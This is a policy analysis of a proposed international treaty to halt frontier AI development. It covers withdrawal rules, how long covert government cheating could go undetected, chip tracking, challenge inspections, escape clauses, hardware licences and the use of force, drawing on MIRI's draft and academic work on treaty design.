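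The duty to give up chips should weaken threats to withdraw, because a state that withdrew by the rules would lose its AI industry. Partners would worry more that it would leave and keep the chips, and a government could raise that fear without openly threatening to do it. In most organisations, members can treat such threats as probable bluffs, since states carry out only about a tenth of them. During a halt, wrongly dismissing a threat could leave a partner far behind in AI, so some members would prepare to race even if they thought it was probably a bluff. Their preparations would make the halt less stable whether or not the threat was real.

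The draft also has no rule for notices that a state suspends or withdraws. A member could copy North Korea, which counted its suspended 1993 notice towards its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. It could give notice, suspend it in the final week in return for a concession, and later claim that only a week of notice remained. The draft should state that revoking a notice cancels it and that any new notice runs for the full 12 months.

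### If a state ignores its notice period

A state that gives notice under MIRI's draft remains a member for 12 months, and inspectors stay in its declared data centres. If it began a forbidden training run in one of them, the inspectors would probably notice quickly, and expelling them would alert the other members that something was wrong. The inspectors might not detect a run at a hidden site.

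Another member could then demand an explanation. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it, half the maximum under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

But the Council works by consensus, so the United States and China could presumably each block a finding against itself. The earlier version, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, let a majority of a 15-member council make such decisions. The newer draft partly makes up for the possible veto by letting any member take Protective Actions without the Council's approval, though the Council reviews them afterwards.

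Nothing in the draft physically stops a state from using chips on its own territory, unless the technical staff had already required devices that can shut the chips down remotely. The draft also sets no automatic penalty for leaving early. Scher and colleagues say they kept to minimal methods of deterrence.

Partners able to stop a state may still decide not to. Plan A would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's if the deal collapsed. Forethought doubts that either would, because the country that did so would expect to lose its own data centres. Its leaders would face a certain and enormous economic loss, and they might no longer believe in the danger that persuaded their predecessors to sign. Under MIRI's draft, partners would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and restarting their own AI programmes,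 and most would probably restart.

A government that expected to respond this way would keep its research teams together and its data centres ready for training so that it could restart quickly. Those preparations would also shorten its own breakout time. If they cut both countries' response time from six months to two and their breakout time from nine months to five, each would still have a three-month margin against the other leaving without notice. But if the halt collapsed, both would be four months closer to superintelligence than if neither had prepared.

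## Cheating on an AI halt in secret: how long it could go unseen

If a government secretly cheats on an AI halt, its partners may take months to notice anything and months more to be sure. No inspector has yet looked for a hidden AI project under a treaty, so estimates of how long detection would take rely mostly on what satellites, sales records and informants can show about ordinary data centres.

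### What a cheating state would hide

Under MIRI's draft, a state could cheat in secret by keeping a cluster larger than 16 H100s outside the declared sites, training a model with more than 10^24 operations, or continuing banned research into better training methods. The training could take place at a hidden site or under a false description at a declared one. A serious attempt at superintelligence would probably involve all three violations.

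Large clusters are the easiest to spot because they use as much electricity as a town. Research is the hardest, because a few people can do some of it on ordinary computers and often only its purpose makes it illegal. The draft lets anyone train a small model, below 10^22 operations, without asking, so a test of a forbidden method could look like a student's project. Scher (2025), the draft's lead author, said in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that small data centres and the research ban would be the hardest parts to verify. He described the plan for checking on research as throwing many methods at the problem and hoping that it works.

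### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments should mainly track chips and not rely on finding secret data centres. Hidden data centres may be hard to detect, and several small ones may be able to train a model together. But few companies can make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

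MIRI's draft would have inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site. To move chips, owners would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would have to watch Chinese factories as closely as Taiwanese ones.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. The draft requires owners to report their clusters, and governments would compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten use counts by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million are in China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably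 brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. The sites Epoch AI has identified hold about 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for the largest data centres, using only public information.

If inspectors could track all new chips, the hidden stock could not grow, and governments would need to search for it only once, when the halt began. But Scher worries that the United States and China might each "siphon a bit off to the side" before monitoring starts. Their best opportunity would come between signing the agreement and its entry into force, when neither could yet demand an inspection.

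### What satellites and electricity records show

An H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. A data centre with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites this large if nobody is hiding them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

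Koopmanschap and Barten base their figure largely on one test. A program that looks for data centres in satellite images recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to show how small a site the program can detect, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. They say nobody can fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, although hiding the larger one would be difficult.

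A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or a hotel. Electricity records are also less useful for finding a site this small, because many factories and offices use as much power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 chips. An intelligence agency could examine every site above 10 megawatts, but not every site above 0.1 megawatts.

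The draft also forbids states to interfere with each other's national technical means or to deliberately conceal things from them. So if a satellite showed that a state had disguised a site, the other states would have found a violation before they knew what was inside.

### How quickly a hidden cluster could break the limit

During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose each H100 manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed. A cluster of 1,000 would then reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about 29 days, while a cluster of 16 would need about five years.

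| Chips | Time to 10^22 (monitoring starts) | Time to 10^24 (the ban) | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | Starting to be hard |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Hard |

The last column follows the judgement of Scher and colleagues. Their own times are shorter (11.7 days for 1,000 chips and two years for 16) because they assume simpler arithmetic, which the chips perform about twice as fast.

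Clusters of around 1,000 chips are a particular problem because they can be used to break the limit within a month, satellites may well miss them, and they cost only about $31 million at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues expect officials to need ten days to register clusters of this size and about two years to find the smallest ones the draft covers. The draft, however, gives governments only 120 days to declare every cluster it covers.

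A state trying to get ahead of existing models would need a much larger run than 10^24 operations. A run of 10^27 operations would take 1,000 chips 79 years and 100,000 chips about nine and a half months. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review set their ban at 10^27. That limit would be much easier to enforce than one at 10^24, because only a cluster big enough to attract attention could break it in a reasonable time. Scher and colleagues prefer the lower limit as a precaution.

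Better algorithms change all these figures. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a job that now takes 1,000 chips 29 days could be done in the same time with 333 chips after one year, 111 after two and 37 after three. A project that needs 10,000 chips today, which satellites would probably find, would need 1,000 in about two years and 100 in a little over four. Hidden chips would wear out in the meantime, but probably not fast enough to offset the better algorithms. If a third of them failed each year while algorithms improved threefold, the remaining chips could still do twice as much each year as the year before.

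If the draft's research ban slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the project that needs 10,000 chips would still need 1,000 after almost six years. But progress can also come in sudden jumps, as it did with the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 in one step, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If a secret laboratory made a discovery like that, its government's partners would not know that clusters they had considered harmless had become dangerous.

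### Inside the declared sites

A state might also cheat at a site that inspectors already visit. The draft requires continuous checks there, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job and inspectors rerun a sample of them on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the chips had no time left for a banned run. Since 10,000 chips can reach 10^24 operations in about three days, the operator of a site that size would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the chips' time to rule out a single banned run in a year. Scher and Thiergart call building computers that both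 governments trust "a tall order".

A proposal from Oxford, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), would record what enters and leaves a data centre. Devices on every cable would calculate a short code from the data passing through. An auditor could later ask the operator for the original data and check it against the code, which would not match if anyone had altered the data. This would prevent the operator from secretly sending out the results of an undeclared training run through those cables. Inspectors would still have to search whatever left the building in other ways.

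Koopmanschap and Barten think existing proposals can control declared sites well enough, because inspectors with lasting doubts could have the power cut to the whole building. That seems technically right, but it assumes the host government would let foreign inspectors turn off some of its most valuable computers.

### Researchers, informants and spies

To check compliance with the research ban, the draft would let American and Chinese officials interview former researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in organisations that might be doing the research secretly. The number of people is manageable, with about 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies and about 70,000 people attending the main AI conferences. But the researchers' own government may sit in on the interviews, so a researcher it had ordered to lie would have little chance to say so.

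Inspectors could also check the code of medium-sized training runs, which may use only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that somebody had been doing banned research. This would work against a careless company, but a government running a secret programme would presumably keep its best ideas out of any code it had to show inspectors.

Keeping track of researchers would be much less useful if AI models did most of the research. Inspectors would have to know what a running model was working on, and Scher and colleagues say this is much harder than detecting whether somebody is training a new one. Companies already monitor some requests, for example to catch users seeking help with biological weapons, but it is not clear how much they miss. This problem will matter more the longer governments wait to agree to a halt.

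Whistleblowers can help expose hidden sites of any size. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful for international checks on clusters as small as 16 chips, but rate satellites as only somewhat useful at 1,000 chips and of no use below that. The draft cancels secrecy agreements that would stop people from reporting violations, bans retaliation and requires members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

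The more people who know about a project, the more likely it is to be exposed. If each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 100 insiders would have a 63 per cent chance of exposure within the year, and one with 20 insiders would have an 18 per cent chance. A government would choose its staff for loyalty, so the true chances may be lower. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed far more than 100 people, yet it operated for more than 14 years under the treaty before a senior insider defected.

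Foreign intelligence agencies would also be looking for violations. Under the draft, the United States and China each run their own verification effort and receive everything the technical staff learn. Other members have no such right. A country such as Brazil might therefore become convinced of a violation much later than the United States or China, or have to decide which of the two to believe.

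### Challenge inspections and the accused's veto

Any member may ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Once the Executive Council calls for one, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must have approved the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

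Under that limit, inspections can confirm a suspicion but are too few to search every possible site. If a country had 1,000 data centres of a suspicious size, inspectors would need 50 years to visit them all.

The 24 hours begin only after the Council agrees, and it decides by consensus with no deadline. The United States and China could decide within hours if the accused country were Canada, but either could block an inspection of its own site, and probably of an ally's site too.

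A blocked inspection would leave the accuser with poor choices. The refusal would be only weak evidence of cheating, as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors was. The accuser could demand an explanation, keep gathering intelligence, or decide that its evidence already justified Protective Actions, which need no Council approval. An inspection is the least dangerous way to settle an accusation, so the veto makes more dangerous ways more likely.

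The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models its inspections, has the opposite rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the MIRI draft adopted this rule while the United States and China were its only Council members, neither could stop an inspection that the other had requested. The limit of 20 inspections a year would then be the main protection against abuse. The two governments might refuse to sign such a treaty, since each would be opening its military data centres to the other at a day's notice. The treaty should at least set a deadline for the Council's decision.

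### The margin for cheating

If a state cheats in secret, its partners' margin is the breakout time minus the detection delay and the response time (B − D − R). If a covert project needs 18 months to reach superintelligence and the partners need six months to respond, they must detect it within 12 months.

The partners can't know in advance when they will detect a secret project, so it makes more sense to treat detection as a matter of chance. Suppose they have the same chance of exposing the project every month, just under 10 per cent, so that detection takes ten months on average. If they must expose it within 12 months to respond in time, their average margin is two months. But the chance that the project is still hidden after 12 months, and that they would respond too late, is e^(−12/10), or about 30 per cent.

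| Average time to detection | Chance the project stays hidden too long (more than 12 months) |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 per cent |
| 10 months | 30 per cent |
| 20 months | 55 per cent |
| 36 months | 72 per cent |

The last row is close to the roughly three years the United States took to become fairly confident that Russia was violating the INF Treaty. An AI project might be easier to find than one type of missile, because it needs a lot of electricity and many scarce chips. The comparison still suggests that an average of ten months is optimistic.

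Using several detection methods at once helps a great deal if they are independent. Six methods, each with an 18 per cent chance of exposing a secret project in a year, would together take ten months on average to detect it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification. However, some of the checks it describes, such as security cameras and the study of building plans, can't be used on a site that inspectors don't know exists. If only four of the six methods worked on a hidden site, its chance of going undetected for a year would rise from 30 to 45 per cent.

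The Council veto also delays detection further. Suppose an intelligence agency became suspicious of a project in its seventh month. If an inspection confirmed the suspicion at once, partners would have five months to spare. If the accused blocked the inspection and the agency needed six more months to be sure, partners would be a month late.

### Cheating and leaving compared

The table compares cheating with the three kinds of open departure. All the figures assume a six-month response. In the middle column, breakout takes nine months for a state that leaves openly and 18 for one that hides, because a secret project has fewer chips and people. The right-hand column shortens both times proportionally, to four and eight months.

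| What the state does | Margin with the longer breakout times | Margin with the shorter breakout times |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves with 12 months' notice | 15 months | 10 months |
| Leaves with 4 months' notice | 7 months | 2 months |
| Openly stops complying, without notice | 3 months | −2 months |
| Cheats; partners are sure after 5 months | 7 months | −3 months |
| Cheats; partners are sure after 10 months | 2 months | −8 months |
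| Cheats; partners are sure after 20 months | −8 months | −18 months |

With the longer times, partners who catch a cheat after ten months are about as badly off as if it had torn up the agreement without notice. Secrecy slows the cheat by nine months, but its partners lose ten months before they are sure it is cheating. With the shorter times, even quick detection comes too late. Partners would have only two months to find a secret project, so if detection still takes ten months on average, the chance that the project stays hidden too long rises from 30 to 82 per cent. The two exits with notice still leave partners time to spare.

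The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that hiding doubles the breakout time. If a secret project could break out in 12 months, partners would have to detect it within six, and it would stay hidden longer than that 55 per cent of the time.

### Could anyone verify a halt?

Optimists mostly study what governments could learn about data centres they already know about. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Ben Harack and colleagues, finds that countries could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require special monitoring hardware in data centres and one data centre that all sides had checked, where they could run tests without exposing each other's secrets. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about Plan A, put the initial cost of verification hardware in the single-digit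 billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the price of each new data centre, which is small compared with the industry it would regulate.

They also say that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. The second point is much stronger for Plan A, under which declared projects continue to advance, than for MIRI's halt, under which they stand still and a secret project would not need to keep pace with anyone. One per cent of the world's stock is about 200,000 chips. Running for a year, they could perform 2,500 times the draft's computing limit, though no single government is likely to control all of them in secret.

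A different argument for optimism is that verification need not be perfect. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a government that wants to cheat without being known as a cheat loses if it slips up even once. It will be deterred if the chance of detection times the harm from being caught exceeds its expected gain. With a 70 per cent chance of being caught in time and a 30 per cent chance of success, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain from success would be more than about 2.3 times the harm from being caught. That would probably be enough to deter cheating on most treaties. But a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military superiority might value success that highly, and a country with a veto and nuclear weapons might expect to suffer little if caught. A government that believed superintelligence would kill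 its own people too would value success far less.

Sceptics focus on undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they reviewed paid more attention to controlling known data centres than to finding hidden ones. They expect detection to be the first part of any agreement to fail as the computing needed for dangerous AI shrinks. The Plan A team's post *additional research for plan a* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, though they think more work could greatly improve the analysis.

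Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon, but most of the methods in their report would take years to develop. Until then, governments would have to rely on inspectors with physical access to count chips and watch what happens to them. A halt that began in 2027 would therefore need more intrusive inspections than one that began in 2032, although waiting would give both sides more time to hide chips.

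Governments could measure much of what this disagreement is about. One agency could try to find every cluster above 1,000 chips in its own country using only satellite images and electricity records, while another compiled the true list from sales records and inspections. Comparing the two lists would show how many clusters the first agency had missed and how long it had taken to find the rest. The test would still overstate the agency's ability to detect cheating, because nobody would have been trying to hide the clusters.

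## How closing one route opens another

A government that dislikes a treaty it has joined can keep complying, withdraw lawfully or cheat. A government that foresees the problem can refuse to join. Drafters who block one of these routes may push governments onto another.

Suppose a government would lose 10 units of value by complying with an AI halt and 6 by leaving, through sanctions and lost trust. It would lose 8 on average by cheating, because its partners would have a 40 per cent chance of catching it and imposing a penalty of 20. The government leaves, and its partners can use the notice period to prepare. If drafters raise the loss from leaving to 15, the government cheats instead, and its partners get no warning. It will comply only if the expected loss from cheating also rises above 10, for example because inspectors raise the chance of catching it to 60 per cent. A government that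 foresees this before signing has to decide whether the halt is worth a loss of 10, and may stay out.

### Why a treaty may need a way out

Most trade agreements contain an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend some of its obligations without breaking or leaving the treaty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, use a game between two governments to explain why. The governments first negotiate what each must do in return for using the clause, such as compensate the other side. They then deal with each other repeatedly, and each year an unpredictable shock at home, such as an import surge that threatens an industry, determines how much each would gain by breaking the rules.

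Without an escape clause, a government that breaks the rules loses the other government's cooperation for good. It will still break them if a shock is large enough to outweigh everything it expects from future cooperation. An escape clause lets it break the rules for a year and return, provided it publicly accepts a penalty.

In the table below, future cooperation is worth 8 to the government.

| Price of using the clause | Ordinary year (breaking the rules would gain 3) | Crisis (breaking the rules would gain 10) |
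|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 4 | Complies | Uses the clause, then returns |
| 9 | Complies | Breaks the treaty for good |

At a price of 4, a government in a crisis gets 14 by using the clause (10 − 4 + 8), 10 by breaking the treaty and 8 by complying. At a price of 9, using the clause gets it only 9, so it breaks the treaty. At a price of 1, the government uses the clause every year, and the treaty achieves little. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that governments facing this kind of uncertainty should choose a moderate price.

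Governments often avoided the main escape clause of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which required them to compensate the exporters they hurt or face retaliation. According to Rosendorff and Milner, governments used that clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but they used the less demanding rules against dumping more than 2,000 times after 1970. They also got around GATT's rules by pressing exporting countries to limit their own sales "voluntarily". The deal that created the World Trade Organization banned these voluntary limits and made the escape clause easier to use by suspending the right to retaliate for the first three years each time a country invoked it. The negotiators evidently believed that countries had turned to worse alternatives because the lawful route was too hard to use. But most of those alternatives were public, so the case doesn't show that governments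 cheat secretly when a lawful route is closed to them.

Arms control treaties rarely have escape clauses, which Rosendorff and Milner attribute to weaker domestic pressure. An AI halt would restrain a huge private industry, so it would face domestic pressure more like that on a trade agreement. But a temporary escape would not work for a halt, because a model trained during the escape would still exist afterward, while a government can lower a tariff again. A halt has to relieve pressure in other ways, such as by letting members raise the training limit together or leave.

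### Good compliance and shallow treaties

Most states comply with most of their treaties, usually without much threat of punishment. From this, some scholars concluded in the 1990s that punishment hardly matters and that better advice, money and transparency can deal with most violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, object that states choose which treaties to make. They compare complying states to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, because it has switched to easier music.

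They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The more they agree to cut, the more each benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. The threat of two periods of retaliation can support a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

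An AI halt would be very deep, because it would stop companies from doing what they now spend enormous sums to do. States' good record of complying with ordinary treaties is therefore weak evidence that they would comply with a halt.

Richardson and Stähler (2018), in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, ask how deep a treaty should be if its members can leave. In their model, two countries agree on a degree of cooperation between 0 and 1, which is the weight each gives to the other's welfare when it sets its own policy. Later, each learns how much the policy matters to it. A country to which it matters much less than to its partner makes sacrifices mainly for the partner's benefit, and may leave, which ends the cooperation.

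In the version they work out in detail, if the two countries' policies affect each other equally, a country will leave full cooperation when the policy matters less than 71 per cent as much to it as to its partner. If the treaty requires only half of full cooperation, the country will leave only when that figure is below 50 per cent. Suppose the United States and China sign a halt when both rate the danger of superintelligence at 10, and a new American president later rates it at 6. The United States would then leave a full halt but stay in a half-strength one.

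Richardson and Stähler prove that the best agreement stops short of complete cooperation but is deep enough that a member might leave. If cooperation is complete, making it slightly shallower loses almost none of the gains, because they are flat near their maximum, and it makes collapse less likely. If a treaty is so shallow that nobody would ever leave, making it slightly deeper brings real gains and adds only a tiny risk of collapse. Some exits can therefore result from good treaty design.

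This seems to favour a higher training limit, which members would find easier to accept. But the model assumes that the gains rise smoothly with depth, which may not be true of a halt. If a training run of 10^27 operations were enough to produce superintelligence, a treaty that permitted such runs might last for decades without preventing it.

Neither Richardson and Stähler's model nor Rosendorff and Milner's allows for secret cheating. Russia cheated on the INF Treaty although it could have left lawfully, which suggests that this omission matters. Easy exit removes the motive to cheat for a government that feels trapped, but not for one that wants its rival to stay bound. An AI halt would therefore need inspectors even if it were easy to leave.

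### Do exit clauses attract members?

States that fear being trapped should prefer treaties that are easy to leave. But they may also want a long notice period, because it stops their partners from leaving abruptly. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, tested for these preferences using 619 environmental treaties and the states that signed them between 2004 and 2014, controlling for each treaty's subject, popularity and strictness.

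| Feature of the treaty | Odds that a state signs it, compared with the odds without the feature |
|---|---|
| More than 12 months' notice, compared with exactly 12 | 8 to 11 times as high |
| Less than 12 months' notice, compared with exactly 12 | About 85 per cent lower |
| No notice period stated, compared with exactly 12 months | About half |
| Sanctions or similar penalties for violations | About 85 per cent lower |

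States were less likely to sign treaties with a quick exit, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply feared being trapped. However, only about 2 per cent of the treaties, roughly a dozen, required more than 12 months' notice. When Peacock and colleagues repeated the analysis for 1994 to 2004, treaties with long notice periods had fewer signatures. They think the effect changed over time, but a dozen treaties are too few to be confident of that. The notice period also may not have caused the difference, since treaties with unusual exit rules probably differ in other ways.

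The result for penalties is more relevant to a halt. It fits the idea that penalizing violations leads some states to stay out of a treaty, although negotiators may also have reserved penalties for problems where states were already reluctant to cooperate.

Peacock and colleagues also found that states prefer familiar notice periods. A state's odds of signing a treaty roughly doubled if it had already signed four treaties with the same notice period rather than one. This slightly favours the 12 months in MIRI's draft over Finke's four months, since a year is the most common period.

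Exit terms vary for other reasons too. Investment treaties differ widely in how long a state stays bound after it decides to leave. Huikuri and Shim (2025), in *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability*, attribute this to domestic uncertainty and the difficulty of making a credible promise to foreign partners. States also sign many security treaties with no exit clause, so a missing clause evidently does not always deter them.

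### Options for an AI halt

Drafters could make a halt harder to abandon in several ways, and each makes some other failure more likely.

| Option | What it makes harder | What it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| No exit clause | Lawful withdrawal | Open breach without notice; refusal to join |
| Exit only after dismantling | Leaving in order to race | Hiding chips before giving notice |
| Fixed term with renewal | Leaving before the term ends | Collapse at renewal |
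| Mutual off-switches | Sudden departure | Tampering; hidden chips; abuse of the switch |
| Chip licences from several states | Sudden departure | Making unlocked chips; abuse of the licence |
| Chips held in third countries | Keeping the chips after leaving | Hidden chips at home; seizure by the host |
| Force as a last resort | Openly racing | Hidden or fortified sites; attacks on a pretext |

### Legal limits on leaving

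Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every state able to develop frontier AI had joined the treaty. Finke points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and to the disputes over withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile and Non-Proliferation treaties.

The naval treaty is a poor precedent. Any member could end it by giving notice, but it would stay in force until at least the end of 1936. By Finke's own account, several members violated it, some only in spirit, before Japan gave notice. Governments that could not leave for 14 years did cheat, as the idea of substitution predicts, but nobody can tell whether an easier exit would have prevented the cheating.

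The bigger problem is that a legal ban on leaving does not keep chips switched off. A determined government would stop complying, and its partners would lose the notice period. With the earlier figures and a breakout time of nine months, their margin would shrink from 15 months to three. Finke himself expects violations to become more likely if a treaty preserves too little sovereignty, especially if partners can't shut down each other's chips.

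A ban on withdrawal might still deter a government that cares about legality, since a president willing to send a lawful withdrawal notice might hesitate to break a treaty outright. Even so, a long notice period looks like the better choice, because it would help partners even if the government had already decided to leave.

MIRI's draft keeps the right to leave but requires a departing state to give up its chips first. A government planning to race would try to hide some before giving notice. The duty would still help if inspectors had a good count of the state's chips. Suppose a state owned a million chips and had hidden 50,000. If it complied, it would leave with only 5 per cent of its computing power, while its partners kept all of theirs. If it refused, its partners would know months before the notice period ended. Scher and colleagues say the purpose is to make partners less likely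 to have to use force against a state that has left.

A fixed term lets unhappy members wait for an agreement to expire. Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to relax the limits. If the parties could not agree on its proposals by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. But companies would lobby against renewal, and a single government could hold out for concessions as the deadline approached.

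The American record implies about a 17 per cent chance of leaving a given treaty within five years. A fixed term with no other exit would make the halt more durable only if the chance of members failing to renew it were lower than that. Finke suggests letting a subset of members approve the move to the next phase, which would reduce a single state's leverage over the others. The treaty could also continue unless members voted to end it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

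### Off-switches and licences

Legal rules only work on governments that follow them, so some proposals would enforce the rules through hardware. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, every new chip could carry a lock that needed regular approval from several countries.

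*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such licences as cryptographic keys that unlock a set amount of computation. Once a chip has used that amount, it stops or slows down until its owner gets a new key. If a state leaves the treaty, its partner only has to stop approving new keys, whereas using a switch would mean acting against that state, possibly during a crisis.

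The amount of computation each licence unlocks would matter a great deal. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 10^26 operations in a month, or 100 times the limit in MIRI's draft. Even in a day, they could perform three and a half times the limit. Licences would therefore be better at stopping a long race than at stopping a single forbidden run.

A government might also use its power over a rival's chips in a dispute unrelated to AI safety. The United States or China could threaten to shut down the other's data centres over Taiwan or tariffs, and a hacker who stole the keys could make the same threat. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest making a licence valid if any one of several major states signs it, so that nobody could disable a country's chips unless all of those states refused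 to sign. But if the United States were one of them, it could leave the halt and license its own chips.

Drafters would have to choose how many signatures to require. Suppose there are five signing states.

| Signatures required | Allies a departing signing state needs to keep its chips running | Other states that must refuse in order to shut down a signing state's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Impossible |
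| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

Requiring signatures from two or three of the five signers looks best. A state that left by itself could not keep its chips running, and no single rival could shut them down. How well this worked would depend heavily on who the five signers were, because a departing state with two loyal allies among them could defeat either rule.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips could always run small jobs and workloads the authorities had already approved, even without a new licence. Ordinary AI services would then keep running during a dispute, so a threat to withhold licences would do less damage. This would suit a halt that allowed people to keep using existing models, but only as long as those models could not do much of the research needed for superintelligence.

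Secret tampering is a more serious danger. If a state found a way around the locks on its own chips, it could race while everyone else's stayed locked, and it could also refuse to sign its rivals' licences. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement that only verifies what chips are doing would probably be more stable than one that physically enforces the rules. A verification-only agreement would be easier to leave, but partners who caught a cheat could respond at once, without first unlocking their own chips.

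Their argument depends on how much a state would gain by moving first. They estimate that both sides would stay in the halt if winning the race were worth about 1.5 times the present balance of power, the first to defect had at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, and racing carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the present balance is worth 1, losing 0 and catastrophe −1, defecting at those limits is worth about 0.9, less than staying, so both sides stay. If secret tampering raised the defector's chance of winning to 90 per cent, defecting would be worth about 1.1, and the locks would have made the halt less stable.

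Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a world in which a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, before anyone could respond. They did not find that plausible in 2025. It becomes more plausible as breakout time shrinks, so the case for locks gets stronger the longer governments wait to agree on a halt.

Locks would also not affect chips that lack them, including the millions already in use. A country with its own chip factories could gradually leave the agreement by making unlocked chips. Members could spread the supply chain so that no country could make advanced chips alone, but China is working hard to avoid that dependence. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), early agreements against secret projects may be critical to a coordinated off-switch, because without them countries may not trust that others have no undetectable projects.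 If the switch covered only declared chips, the country with the most hidden chips would have the advantage.

### Chips abroad and the use of force

Members could also place important data centres in third countries, as they would under Plan A. The host could then seize the chips or sell its cooperation to the highest bidder. Spreading the sites among several hosts would limit what any one of them could gain, and a small country would hesitate to seize chips from the United States or China. However, seizing the chips would not recover a model that the owner had already copied back to its own country. Governments would also be reluctant to send military computers abroad, and the computers they kept at home would give them a reason to resist inspection.

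The last resort in MIRI's draft is force. A government might attack a rival's data centres on weak or invented evidence, much as the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003. To guard against this, Scher and colleagues require an attacker to explain publicly its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or resources or to change a government. The Executive Council can penalise an unnecessary or disproportionate attack.

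They argue that states would act in self-defence whatever the treaty said, so clear rules should strengthen deterrence and limit abuse. That is reasonable for attacks by smaller members, but the United States and China, the members best able to carry out an attack, could presumably veto any penalty against themselves.

The threat of force also changes how a state would race. A government that expected a large, open data centre to be bombed would have good reason to build it underground, spread the work over many small sites, or stay in the halt agreement and cheat secretly. Its partners would then have to find the project before they could attack it, and a state that had prepared for an attack would be harder to stop even after they found it.
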